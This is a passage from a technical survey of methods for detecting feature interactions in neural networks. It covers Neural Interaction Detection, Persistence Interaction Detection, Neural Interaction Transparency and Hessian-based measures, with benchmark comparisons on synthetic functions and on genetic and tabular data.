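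In practice, training may stop before the L1 penalty has shrunk useless weights to 0. Tsang and colleagues multiply the sum of absolute weights by 0.00005 on real data and stop training early to avoid overfitting. At that strength, the penalty alone would take two million steps to shrink a weight from 1 to 0 under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. Optimisers that adapt the step size can be much faster, but Serra and colleagues found that always-off units can keep large weights despite an L1 penalty, which suggests that some useless paths survive.

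Weights on irrelevant inputs can become large without affecting predictions much. In one experiment, Kingston and colleagues generated data from a linear rule with three inputs, then trained a network with two hidden units on those inputs and twelve irrelevant ones. The largest signed path sums, about 3.5 each, belonged to two of the irrelevant inputs, while the true coefficients of the three relevant inputs were 0.3, −0.6 and −0.5. On a plot, the network's outputs nearly coincided with those of a correct network with only three inputs.

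The penalty also leaves in place cancelling paths that are needed to fit the true function. If that function is 0.5A + min(B, 1), the path through C makes the output rise with B, and the path through D stops the rise at 1. Removing either path would increase the error, so NID still gives B an aggregated weight of 2, although the output never changes by more than 1 per unit of B. A's aggregated weight of 0.5 is exact, so even after successful training NID can rank interactions at B too high relative to those at A.

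## How well does the ranking recover known interactions?

To test NID, we need data whose interactions we already know. In 2018, Tsang and colleagues generated such data from ten functions of ten inputs, the same functions they used to choose the minimum of the weights as their measure of interaction strength. On average, NID ranked an interacting pair of inputs above a non-interacting pair 92% of the time. Other researchers have since tested NID on biological data and on the same ten functions, with more mixed results.

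### The ten functions

The functions contain both pairwise and larger interactions, some of which overlap. For each function, Tsang and colleagues drew 30,000 data points and split them equally into training, validation and test sets. In nine of the ten functions, all inputs were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They trained ten networks per function, each with four hidden layers of ReLU units, and dropped the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring networks.

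The score is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pair of inputs that interact ranks above a randomly chosen pair that don't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The ten inputs form 45 pairs, of which between 6 and 15 interact, depending on the function. An interaction among more than two inputs counts as all the pairs within it.

The comparison included four older methods that do not use neural networks:

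- Two-way ANOVA (analysis of variance) adds a product of two inputs to a linear model and tests whether its coefficient differs from zero.
- Hierarchical lasso fits all the main effects and products at once, with a penalty that removes most of the products.
- RuleFit, by Friedman and Popescu, fits a model made of simple rules and measures how far the average joint effect of two inputs departs from the sum of their average separate effects.
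- Additive Groves, by Sorokina and colleagues, trains an ensemble of decision trees that cannot contain the candidate interaction, and checks whether it predicts worse than an unrestricted ensemble.

The table gives the average AUC over all ten functions and the results for five of them.

| Method | F₂ | F₄ | F₅ | F₆ | F₇ | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical lasso | 0.636 | 0.634 | 0.625 | 0.730 | 0.571 | 0.698 |
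| ANOVA | 0.468 | 0.563 | 0.544 | 0.780 | 0.726 | 0.721 |
| RuleFit | 0.698 | 0.689 | 0.797 | 0.811 | 0.666 | 0.764 |
| Additive Groves | 0.88 | 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| NID, ordinary network | 0.79 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| NID, with one-input networks | 0.85 | 0.996 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

ANOVA and hierarchical lasso do badly because they test only for products. For example, F₄ contains the term (x₁x₄)². When both inputs are spread evenly around zero, x₁x₄ is uncorrelated with its square, so the best coefficient for the product is zero and both methods miss the interaction.

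Additive Groves comes closer to matching NID, whose lead comes almost entirely from F₅ and F₆, where Tsang and colleagues suspect that the trees could not fit the function well enough. On the other eight functions, Additive Groves averages 0.93, while NID averages 0.91 with ordinary networks and 0.93 with one-input networks added. NID's main advantage is speed, because it trains one network instead of testing each candidate interaction separately. In another test, with random noise added to the data, NID was about as good as Additive Groves at ranking true interactions of any order before the first false one, and it ran orders of magnitude faster.

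Later papers have used the same functions to compare new methods. *Meta-ANOVA* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an average AUC of 0.922 using only a network's outputs, compared with 0.951 for NID. The NID figure is copied from a rerun by the researchers who introduced PID.

### Main effects that hide or imitate interactions

The one-input networks that NID can add to fit main effects improve the ranking on F₄ but worsen it on F₆. F₄ contains two main effects, x₉ and 1/(1 + x₁₀²). An ordinary network has to compute them with hidden units that also receive the other inputs, so x₉ and x₁₀ can appear to interact with those inputs. When one-input networks fit these terms instead, the AUC rises from 0.85 to 0.996.

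F₆ contains the term √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), an interaction of order 3. If x₁₀ is near 1 or −1 and the other two are small, then

√(x₈² + x₉² + 1) ≈ 1 + ½x₈² + ½x₉²

which is a sum of separate effects. Tsang and colleagues plotted the one-input networks for x₈, x₉ and x₁₀ and found that each had learned a parabola of about this shape. The approximation is good even away from the edges. Over the whole range of the inputs, the best multiple of x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀² explains 96% of the variance of the square root. That leaves little for the main network to learn, and the L1 penalty discourages it from learning the rest.

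This explains the drop in AUC from 0.98 to 0.70. Three of the eight true pairs in F₆ come from the square root. A ranking that put the other five first and these three last would have an AUC of 5/8, or 0.625.

The ordinary network's 0.98 is not necessarily better. At least 96% of the square root's variance comes from main effects. Units that compute all three parabolas have large weights from all three inputs, whether or not the network has learned the interaction. NID may therefore have ranked these pairs highly for the same reason it ranked false pairs highly on F₄. Without F₆, the average AUC is 0.94 with one-input networks and 0.92 without them.

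### Many inputs and real data

Tsang and colleagues also tested NID on a function of 1,000 inputs, using 10,000 data points and a network with five hidden layers. Of the 499,500 pairs of inputs, 950 interacted. The AUC was 0.984, which means that an average of 1.6% of the non-interacting pairs, or about 8,000, ranked above each interacting pair. A few badly ranked interacting pairs could account for much of this, so the top of the list may still have been accurate, but we can't tell from the AUC.

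The same problem affects applications. *Are gene-by-environment interactions leveraged in multi-modality neural networks for breast cancer prediction?* cites AUCs of 0.79 to 0.98 in simulations to support using NID. Its network has 59,340 pairs of inputs, so even with an AUC of 0.98, more than a thousand false pairs would rank above the average true pair.

The true interactions in real data are unknown, so Tsang and colleagues checked whether the top-ranked interactions were enough for good predictions. They used the additive model that sets NID's cutoff to measure how far the top interactions closed the gap in predictive performance between a model with only main effects and the full network.

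| Data | Inputs | Gap closed | Interactions added (median) | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 8 | 99% | 2 | 2 |
| Hourly bike rentals | 12 | 98.8% | 12 | 4.7 |
| Higgs boson detection | 30 | 98% | 11 | 4 |
| Letter recognition | 16 | 101.1% | 1 | 16 |

The percentages are high partly because the cutoff rule requires the additive model to match the full network on the validation data. We should therefore expect a result near 100% on the test data.

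The number and size of the interactions are more informative. For house prices, two of the 28 possible pairs were enough, which is good evidence that the ranking found the important ones. For letter recognition, where the task was to tell the letters A–M from N–Z, the only interaction contained all 16 inputs. Adding it gave the additive model an unrestricted network over every input, so its match with the full network is not evidence about which inputs interact. The results for bike rentals and the Higgs boson are some evidence, but weaker than the result for house prices, because an interaction term with unnecessary inputs can predict as well as one without them.

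### Larger interactions

NID did worst in a test with 200 inputs and a yes-or-no output that depended on products of two to five inputs. The formula could include a product of three inputs without including the products of all its pairs. Tsang and colleagues compared NID with Shooter, a form of logistic regression that assumes interactions are products. Precision is the share of reported interactions that are true, and recall is the share of true interactions that the method reports.

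| Order | NID precision | NID recall | Shooter precision | Shooter recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 21% | 87.5% | 100% |
| 3 | 91% | 19% | 96% | 96% |
| 4 | 60% | 21% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 73% | 30% | 100% | 100% |

Shooter had the advantage of assuming the correct form of interaction, but this doesn't fully explain the difference. In a similar test with only pairs, NID had an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.925 for another method that assumes interactions are products. Tsang and colleagues blame the way NID searches for larger interactions. Every set that NID reported was a subset or superset of another, so it missed many products that did not fit this pattern.

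NID also often merges pairs that share inputs into one larger interaction, even though it often ranks such pairs perfectly when it scores only pairs. A good AUC for pairs therefore doesn't guarantee that NID will find the right larger interactions.

Later tests found the opposite error, in which pairs hide a larger interaction. In *Detecting statistical interactions in immune receptor data*, Minotto, Hobæk Haff and colleagues (2025) simulated antibody sequences of 15 amino acids, in which certain combinations of amino acids largely determined whether an antibody would bind to its target. The researchers encoded each sequence as about 215 binary inputs and compared NID with six other methods, usually on 100 datasets per setting.

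When the combination was a pair, most methods ranked it first in over 80 of the 100 datasets, even with 1,000 sequences, and NID did about as well as the others. Combinations of three were harder to recover. With 1,000 sequences, only one method, a search over logical formulas, ranked the triple first every time, while NID and several others tended to rank a pair from the triple first. With 10,000 sequences, all the methods that can detect triples did better, but those based on logical formulas or decision trees still ranked the triple first more reliably than NID. NID was by far the fastest. The most accurate method for triples took about 60 hours on 10,000 sequences and over 500 hours on 100,000.

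### Correlated inputs

Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between inputs can make NID report false interactions or miss true ones. They drew the inputs of all ten test functions independently, so the average AUC doesn't measure how serious this problem is.

In *Beyond Interaction Scores*, Gao and Sun (2026) tested their method LENS, which trains two models on separate data and keeps the interactions that both have learned. The data contained one true interaction, the product of two inputs, and a noisy copy of each input that had a correlation of 0.9 with the original. In 19 of 20 runs with ensembles of decision trees, LENS reported the true pair and two false pairs involving copies. In 56 of 60 runs with neural networks, it reported only the true pair.

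Both tree models had learned the false pairs, at about a seventh of the strength of the true pair. A method that reads a model correctly should therefore report such interactions, even though they are not true of the data.

Correlation matters particularly in genetics, because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. Two measured variants can jointly act as a proxy for an unmeasured third, and a network may then combine them as if they interacted. *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores* (2025) calls this joint tagging. To address it, the paper weights each variant beforehand by a coefficient that accounts for the correlations, then compares networks with nonlinear activation functions to networks without them. Only the nonlinear networks can represent interactions, so they should predict better if the interactions are real and the networks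 have learned them.

### Networks built from genes

In most trained networks, every input reaches every hidden unit. *Detecting genetic interactions with visible neural networks* (van Hilten, Melograna and colleagues, 2025) instead uses networks whose connections follow biology. Each genetic variant connects only to the units for its own gene, so variants in different genes can't interact at the gene units. NID's formula works on these networks unchanged.

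The researchers first simulated diseases that depended on one interacting pair of variants, with no main effects. They analysed only the 142 of 280 simulations in which the networks predicted the disease better than chance. They scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the true pair ranks first and falls quickly if false pairs rank above it. NID averaged 0.63. Two methods that use derivatives or changes in the inputs' importance scores did slightly better on the same networks, with 0.68 and 0.70. Epiblaster, a statistical method that needs no neural network, averaged 0.80.

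A second set of 384 simulations used more realistic genetic data, and most of them included main effects. NID was usually the best of the methods that detect interactions from trained neural networks, but a method based on decision trees did best overall. All the methods had difficulty with recessive interactions, and the networks had difficulty learning interactions between variants in different genes.

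van Hilten and colleagues then applied the methods to data on inflammatory bowel disease from 66,280 people. NID's top pair consisted of two variants in the gene NOD2, both known causes of Crohn's disease. This doesn't show that the two interact, because NID favours inputs with large weights and these variants have strong effects of their own. The researchers therefore took the top 100 pairs from each of seven rankings and tested them by logistic regression on people whose data they had not used for training. Seven pairs remained significant after correction for the number of tests. NID is useful here for producing a short list, since testing all pairs of the 38,825 variants would mean correcting for over 750 million tests.

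Even interactions that several methods agree on may contribute little to predictions. Minotto and colleagues ran their seven methods on 45,361 real antibody sequences and found 14 pairs that appeared in the top ten of more than one method. But adding all the detected interactions to a logistic regression raised its AUC for predicting which antibodies bind only from 0.88 to 0.89.

### Errors in learning and errors in reading

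All of the tests with known answers compare NID's ranking with the interactions in the data, but NID infers interactions from a network's weights. NID can therefore read the weights correctly and still score lower because the network missed a real interaction or learned a false one.

In the genetic simulations, van Hilten and colleagues found that the methods tended to detect the interaction better in networks that predicted the disease better (correlation above 0.6). In the simulations without main effects, NID's score rose from 0.63 to 0.89 when the researchers kept only networks with a prediction AUC of at least 0.6.

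We can find errors in reading interactions from the weights by applying several methods to the same trained network. Gao and Sun did this for twelve functions, including the original ten, with 32 runs of each. They measured the share of true pairs that ranked in the top 15, as well as average precision, which is high only if few false pairs rank above the true ones.

| Method | True pairs in the top 15 | Average precision |
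|---|---|---|
| LENS ranking, from outputs | 95% | 0.96 |
| Integrated Hessians, from second derivatives | 94% | 0.95 |
| NID, from weights | 67% | 0.62 |

The other two methods found nearly all the true pairs, so the networks must have learned them, and most of NID's misses were errors in reading the weights. The activation function may explain some of the gap. These networks used softplus, which suits a method based on second derivatives, whereas NID's use of the minimum of the weights suits ReLU better. Even so, this result is the clearest evidence that NID can miss interactions that a network has learned.

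Some pairs on the list of true interactions interact weakly or not at all when the inputs lie between 0 and 1, as they do in a later version of the data. Gao and Sun used that version to calculate the strength of all 104 true pairs in the ten functions. In 40 of the pairs, the interaction was smaller than 2% of the standard deviation of the function's output. Of these, 38 were weak pairs within larger interactions, and the other two did not interact at all. For example, F₅ contains |x₆ + x₇|, which equals x₆ + x₇ when neither input is negative. These inputs do interact on the original range of −1 to 1.

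## What do the later layers and the way of training add?

NID detects interacting inputs only at the first hidden layer, and summarises the later layers in one aggregated weight for each unit in that layer. Persistence Interaction Detection (PID), by Liu and colleagues, uses the connections of the whole network. It applies an idea from persistent homology, a branch of topology that analyses an object at many levels of detail and treats the features that persist across the most levels as the most important.

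PID first divides every absolute weight by the largest one in the network, so each edge has a strength between 0 and 1. It then adds the edges to an empty graph, from strongest to weakest. PID records the birth of a set of inputs when all of them, and no others, have a path to the output, and its death when another input also gets a path. The difference in edge strength between birth and death measures how clearly the set is separated from the other inputs.

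The network with the false top pair from the section on NID's ranking can serve as an example:

A = ReLU(2x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.1x₄)

B = ReLU(0.2x₂ + x₃ + x₄)

C = ReLU(0.5A + B)

D = ReLU(B)

y = C − D

The largest weight is 2, so the edges arrive in this order:

| Strength | Edges added | Inputs with a path to the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ to A | None |
| 0.75 | x₂ to A | None |
| 0.5 | x₃ and x₄ to B, B to C and D, C and D to y | x₃, x₄ |
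| 0.25 | A to C | All four |
| 0.1 | x₂ to B | All four |
| 0.05 | x₄ to A | All four |

The set {3, 4} is born at 0.5 and dies at 0.25. The set {1, 2} is never born, because x₃ and x₄ already have paths to the output when x₁ and x₂ get theirs. To avoid missing such sets, PID treats each first-layer unit as if it were the only one in its layer. It then squares the gaps and adds them up over the units.

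| Set | Unit | Birth | Death | Gap | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | A | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| {1, 2, 4} | A | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| {3, 4} | B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| {2, 3, 4} | B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

A pair's score is the total for all sets that contain it, which is 0.17 for {3, 4} and 0.0425 for {1, 2}. PID ranks all six pairs in the same order as NID, with the false pair {3, 4} first. Like NID, it ignores signs, so it cannot detect that the paths from B through C and D cancel.

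### Computing the births and deaths

In a large network, PID finds the connections by matrix multiplication. At each threshold, it replaces every weight with 1 if the edge is at least that strong and with 0 otherwise, then multiplies these mask matrices. At a threshold of 0.5, the masks above the first hidden layer multiply to (0, 2), so no path leads from A to the output and two lead from B. The first-layer mask has the rows (1, 1, 0, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1, 1) for B. A set is a candidate at a unit if it contains exactly the inputs with nonzero entries in the unit's row and the unit has a path to the output. At 0.5, {3, 4} is therefore a candidate at B, but {1, 2} is not yet one at A.

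Liu and colleagues note that the procedure amounts to building maximum spanning trees. A maximum spanning tree connects all the vertices of a graph without loops and has the largest possible total weight. Kruskal's algorithm builds one by considering the edges from strongest to weakest and keeping each edge that joins two parts not yet connected. Liu and colleagues also concede that much of the theory of persistent homology no longer applies, because a connection between a group of inputs and the output is not a standard topological object.

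The first-layer score can be written without topology. A path is as strong as its weakest edge, and u is the strength of the strongest path from a unit to the output. If the edge from input i to the unit has strength cᵢ, the strongest path from that input through the unit to the output has strength min(cᵢ, u). The gap for a set of inputs is the smallest of these values inside the set minus the largest outside it, or zero if the difference is negative.

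This formula helps explain why PID and NID often agree. Suppose at least one input has no weight into the unit. If PID added up the gaps without squaring them, the pair {i, j} would score min(cᵢ, cⱼ, u) at that unit, while NID multiplies the smaller of the two weights by z. Both scores depend on the weaker input. In the later layers, z adds up all the paths to the output while u depends only on the strongest, so adding weak paths can raise a unit's NID score without affecting its PID score.

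### Stability

Liu and colleagues prove that small changes to the weights cannot change PID's scores much. If no edge strength changes by more than δ and PID finds a set in both the old and the new network, that set's score changes by at most 12Nδ, where N is the number of units in the chosen layer.

For the first layer, the formula for the gap gives a shorter proof and a tighter bound. Changing every edge by at most δ changes u, and each min(cᵢ, u), by at most δ, so the gap changes by at most 2δ. Since gaps lie between 0 and 1, their squares change by at most 4δ, and the total over the N units changes by at most 4Nδ. The bound also covers sets that appear in only one of the two networks.

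NID's search for larger interactions lacks this property. If a unit has weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.499, NID gives the first two inputs a score of 0.5 times z. Raising the third weight to 0.501 makes the first and third inputs the top pair, and the original pair's score at that unit drops to zero. In PID, the original pair's gap is already close to zero before the order changes.

Even with a bound on the scores, the ranking may be unstable. In a test on a network with 64 first-layer units, random changes of up to 0.001 in edge strength changed the score by 0.09, and changes of up to 0.1 changed it by 0.20. In a larger network trained on real data, the scores of the top ten sets ranged from 2.2 to 0.19, so score changes of this size could reorder the lower part of such a list.

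### Does PID find more true interactions?

Liu and colleagues repeated NID's original test on the same ten functions and applied both PID and NID to the same trained networks. PID's average AUC was 0.957 and NID's was 0.951. The table shows the functions where the two methods differed most or where PID did worse, with standard deviations across trials.

| Function | NID | PID |
|---|---|---|
| F₂ | 0.776 ± 0.043 | 0.804 ± 0.057 |
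| F₄ | 0.916 ± 0.063 | 0.935 ± 0.039 |
| F₇ | 0.880 ± 0.026 | 0.888 ± 0.028 |
| F₁₀ | 0.989 ± 0.030 | 0.987 ± 0.035 |
| Average of all ten | 0.951 | 0.957 |

The difference of 0.006 is tiny. Each function has a few hundred combinations of a true pair and a false pair, and PID orders one to three more of them correctly. About three quarters of the difference comes from F₂ and F₄, where the difference is smaller than the spread across trials. PID also had the higher average with other network sizes and penalty strengths, so it may have a slight advantage on these functions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the later layers mattered little in this setting.

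They also tested whether the detected interactions improve predictions. For each of the top ten sets, they created a new input with one category for every combination of the original values, and trained random forests on the enlarged data. The table gives the forests' AUC, including a comparison with ten randomly chosen sets.

| Data | Original inputs | Random sets | NID | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
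| Amazon employee access | 0.838 | 0.778 | 0.832 | 0.846 |
| Higgs boson | 0.742 | 0.742 | 0.742 | 0.742 |
| Credit card | 0.956 | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.963 |
| Spam email | 0.968 | 0.969 | 0.972 | 0.974 |
| Diabetes | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.804 | 0.810 |

PID never does worse than NID, but its largest lead, 0.014 on the Amazon data, is about half the standard deviation of NID's result there. On the diabetes data, the lead is 0.006 and both standard deviations are above 0.03. These results are too close to show that using the whole network helps.

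Research on a related measure also suggests that the later layers may add little. *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* (Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues, 2023) studied neural persistence, which scores a network's complexity by adding edges in the same order within each layer. In the later layers of image classifiers, the study found no relevant pattern in the positions of the large weights, and the measure reflected little more than the variance of the weights. If the same holds in the networks analysed with PID, most first-layer units may have similarly strong paths to the output.

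### A change of scale that should not matter

A network computes the same function if we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any c > 0 and divide its outgoing weights by c. *Flat oceans* (2026) notes that this also holds for leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope below zero. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) studies the whole group of such rescalings, in which every unit can have its own factor.

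NID's score stays the same under such a rescaling, as it should. PID compares individual edges instead of multiplying along paths, so its births and deaths can change. The table shows the effect of rescaling one unit of the example network at a time.

| | Original | B rescaled with c = 1/5 | A rescaled with c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID score of {1, 2} (true) | 0.0425 | 0.0068 | 0.000006 |
| PID score of {3, 4} (false) | 0.17 | 0.0011 | 0.0017 |
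| PID's AUC | 5/9 | 7/9 | 4/9 |
| NID's AUC | 5/9 | 5/9 | 5/9 |

All three networks compute the same output for every input, but PID's ranking ranges from fairly good to worse than guessing. The stability theorem does not rule this out, because the changes to the weights are large.

The same problem affects other scores. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) points out that if we rank hidden units by the variance of their values, rescaling can change the ranking arbitrarily. Multiplying each variance by the sum of the unit's squared outgoing weights removes the dependence on scale.

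Liu and colleagues also describe a version of PID for a single input vector, which multiplies each weight by the value of the unit below it. This removes the edges that leave switched-off units but doesn't solve the scaling problem, because rescaling a unit still multiplies the strengths of its incoming edges by c while leaving those of its outgoing edges unchanged.

In practice, training restricts the scale. For a given function, an L1 penalty is lowest when each unit's incoming and outgoing absolute weights have equal sums. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squared weights, is lowest when the sums of squares are equal. PID's results should therefore vary less between networks trained with the same penalty than the table suggests, though two penalties can still produce different rankings for the same function.

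### The type and strength of the penalty

The type of penalty hardly matters for NID. Tsang and colleagues compared six penalties on the ten functions, using networks with separate parts for main effects. They increased the strength of each penalty until the network began to underfit.

| Penalty | NID's average AUC |
|---|---|
| L1 | 0.94 |
| L2 | 0.94 |
| Group lasso, by input | 0.95 |
| Group lasso, by hidden unit | 0.94 |
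| Sparse group lasso, by input | 0.93 |
| Sparse group lasso, by hidden unit | 0.94 |

Group lasso pushes whole groups of weights to zero, here all the first-layer weights from one input or all those into one hidden unit. The sparse version also pushes individual weights to zero. L2 shrinks weights but rarely makes them exactly zero. The differences in NID's accuracy between these penalties are no larger than the reported spreads of about 0.03, so its accuracy does not seem to require exact zeros.

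The strength of the penalty matters much more. When Liu and colleagues made the L1 penalty ten times stronger, NID's average AUC fell from 0.951 to 0.876 and PID's from 0.957 to 0.885. On F₆, NID fell from 0.999 to 0.740 and PID from 1 to 0.769. With the stronger penalty, the network fitted the square root in F₆ as three separate curves, each using different first-layer units, and did not learn the interaction. The test error rose but stayed below 0.01, so a network can predict well without learning an interaction that is present in the data.

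### Training a network in separate blocks

Even when the first hidden layer keeps two interactions apart, the next layer usually mixes them. In *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)*, Tsang, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained networks with four hidden layers of 100 units on x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. With an L1 or L2 penalty, relatively few first-layer units had connections from both pairs. In the second layer, nearly all the units that had learned either pair had connections from both, even after the researchers removed weak weights. This helps explain why looking for interactions in the first layer works, and why searching later layers for units that combine inputs would produce many false candidates.

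NIT prevents the mixing by splitting the network into blocks, usually 20. Each block has its own hidden units and can receive any of the inputs, but no connections run between blocks, and the output is the sum of the blocks. Every block also has a gate for each input, which training pushes towards 0 (closed) or 1 (open). If kᵢ is the sum of the gates in block i, approximately the number of inputs it uses, the penalty is

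max(largest kᵢ − K, 0) + λ · (average kᵢ over the blocks in use)

The first term penalises any block with more than K inputs, and the second favours small blocks. For example, if three blocks use 3, 2 and 1 inputs and K is 2, the penalty is 1 + 2λ. Once no block has more than K inputs and the gates have settled, the researchers fix the gates, reset the weights and train again.

The finished network cannot contain an interaction among more than K inputs, because each term in the sum depends on at most K of them. With K = 2, every term can be drawn as a curve or a heat map. One training run is enough to choose the interactions and fit them, whereas testing every pair requires a separate model for each.

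The table compares NIT with other models. Lower errors and higher AUCs are better, and the AUCs here measure how well the models predict. The pairwise model is built from decision trees.

| Model | House prices (error) | Bike rentals (error) | Hospital readmission (AUC) | Photographs of cats and deer (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects only | 0.506 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.829 |
| Main effects and pairs | 0.435 | 0.307 | 0.73 | Did not converge |
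| NIT, lowest K tested | 0.448 (K = 2) | 0.31 (K = 2) | 0.76 (K = 2) | 0.849 (K = 10) |
| NIT, highest K tested | 0.43 (K = 4) | 0.240 (K = 4) | 0.77 (K = 6) | 0.860 (K = 20) |
| Ordinary network | 0.445 | 0.22 | 0.771 | 0.860 |

For house prices, pairs alone almost match the ordinary network, consistent with NID's finding that two pairs were enough. For bike rentals, pairs close about 73% of the gap between main effects and the ordinary network, and interactions up to order 4 close about 94%. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, which published the paper, warned that the ordinary networks were smaller than the NIT models, so the comparison may favour NIT.

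Another reviewer pointed out that the penalty counts connections, not interactions. If the inputs are never negative, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₃ + x₄) is the sum of the four inputs, but NIT would count them as interacting. K is therefore a reliable upper limit on the order, but the blocks can group inputs that don't interact. Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find the correct interactions, and leave improving NIT as a detection method to future work.

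They also tried a version without blocks, in which every weight has a gate. Multiplying the gate matrices shows which inputs reach each unit in the last hidden layer, and the penalty applies to the number of these inputs. The error was 0.43 on house prices, with interactions up to order 3, and 0.26 on bike rentals, with interactions up to order 6.

### Later ways to separate interactions

Several later methods also build separate parts for main effects and interactions. *An interpretable neural network model through piecewise linear approximation* (2020) adapts NIT by fitting main effects with piecewise linear functions and encouraging the blocks to learn pairs. *Higher-Order Causal Structure Learning with Additive Models* (2025) uses sparse interaction additive networks. These are built by training an ordinary network, selecting the network's important interactions, and then training an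 additive model that contains only those.

*Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions* (2025) selects the inputs in stages, then gives each main effect its own small network and puts all the interacting inputs into one shared network. This shows which inputs may interact, but not which of them interact with each other. In *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026), the user sets the number of input pairs and the model learns which pairs to use. Each small network begins with a weighted mixture of the inputs, and the weights gradually concentrate until the mixture is close to a single input.

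Other methods leave the connections in place and penalise the interactions themselves. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) adds terms to the training objective that encourage or suppress interactions, depending on how many other inputs they involve as context. *The Quadrilateral Loss* penalises the squared mixed difference between one input and all the others together. On the California housing data, a weak penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction from a network with one hidden layer, while the mean squared error rose only from 0.370 to 0.378.

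An ordinary network can therefore contain many interactions that it barely needs for its predictions, and a method that reads the weights correctly will report them. The size of an interaction early in training also poorly predicts whether it remains after training with the penalty. In twenty runs on four datasets, the rank correlation between an input's interaction early in training and at the end averaged 0.25 and ranged from −0.26 to 0.81.

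*The Quadrilateral Loss* also compares two ways to turn a dense network into an exactly additive one. The first shrinks all but the largest incoming weight of each first-layer unit during training, then removes the remaining connections between different inputs. Its error was 0.439 in a single run. The second penalises mixed differences before removing the connections. Its error averaged 0.395 over three runs, close to the 0.388 of a network that was additive from the start.

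## How can interactions be measured from the network's outputs and derivatives?

A network's weights are the same for every input, so a score such as NID's describes what the network could do somewhere in its range. To find out what it does near actual data, we can run it and compare its outputs or derivatives. Friedman and Popescu, in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, measure the interaction between two inputs of a smooth function by averaging the squared second derivative over the data:

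average of (∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ)²

Squaring keeps positive and negative interactions at different points from cancelling. Friedman and Popescu, who work with models made of many simple rules, warn that rules containing both inputs don't prove an interaction. The rules can cancel one another, so one has to analyse the whole function. Hidden units that take both inputs can cancel one another too, so they don't prove an interaction either.

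In practice they use a statistic that needs only outputs. Let Fᵢⱼ be the average output when inputs i and j have given values and the other inputs take their values from each data point in turn. Let Fᵢ and Fⱼ be the averages when only one input is held fixed, and shift all three to have mean zero. Then

H² = Σ (Fᵢⱼ − Fᵢ − Fⱼ)² / Σ Fᵢⱼ²

summed over the data points. H² is the share of the pair's joint effect that the two separate effects don't explain. To see how large it gets by chance, Friedman and Popescu retrain the model on artificial data without interactions. In a test with 100 inputs, of which eight mattered, they correctly found one interaction among three inputs and another between two.

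H can be misleadingly large when its denominator is close to zero. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) applied H to an ensemble of decision trees and found that it missed the true interaction and ranked two pairs of irrelevant inputs highest. A likely reason is that the joint effect of irrelevant inputs is close to zero, so H divides one tiny number by another. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of the whole output instead if only influential interactions matter.

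H can also miss an interaction because it averages over the other inputs before squaring. For example, in x₁x₂x₃, with x₃ spread evenly around zero, the average joint effect of x₁ and x₂ is zero. The second derivative with respect to x₁ and x₂ is x₃, and its average square is positive, so averaging the squared derivative detects the interaction.

### Why a ReLU network's Hessian is zero

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to pairs of inputs. It is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, because the network is linear between its kinks.

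The slope of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with respect to x₁ is 0 on one side of the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 and 1 on the other. The Hessian is zero on both sides and doesn't exist on the line. Yet the mixed difference is 1 when both inputs go from 0 to 1. For a smooth function, the mixed difference equals the integral of the mixed second derivative over the rectangle. Here the entire integral comes from the line, and a randomly chosen point has zero probability of landing on it. Averaging the Hessian over many random points therefore gives zero, as Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) point out in *SmoothHess*.

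One remedy is to replace every ReLU in the trained network with a softplus of adjustable sharpness β:

φ(a) = ln(1 + e^(βa))/β

Softplus gets closer to ReLU as β increases. Its second derivative is a bump around a = 0 with height β/4, and the area under the bump is always 1. But the area under its square is β/6, so Friedman and Popescu's average depends on β as well as on the network, and grows without limit as softplus approaches ReLU.

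Gradient-NID, which Torop and colleagues credit to Tsang and colleagues, measures an interaction by the squared Hessian entry at one input vector. Despite its name, it uses derivatives instead of NID's formula, and it requires a smooth network, such as one trained with softplus. It can miss an interaction if the network is nearly flat at the chosen point.

### Adding up the Hessian along a path

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, avoid this problem by following a straight path from a baseline x′ to the input x. A baseline is a reference input meant to represent missing information, such as a black image. Their method, Integrated Hessians, builds on Integrated Gradients, which scores a single input by its change from the baseline times its average slope along the path:

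φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′) dα, for α from 0 to 1

This score is itself a function of all the inputs, so we can apply the same formula to it again. For two different inputs, the result is

Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) · ∫∫ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ at x′ + αβ(x − x′) dα dβ

where β is now a second position along the path, also running from 0 to 1, and not the sharpness. There is also a term Γᵢᵢ for each input alone. All the terms together add up to f(x) − f(x′).

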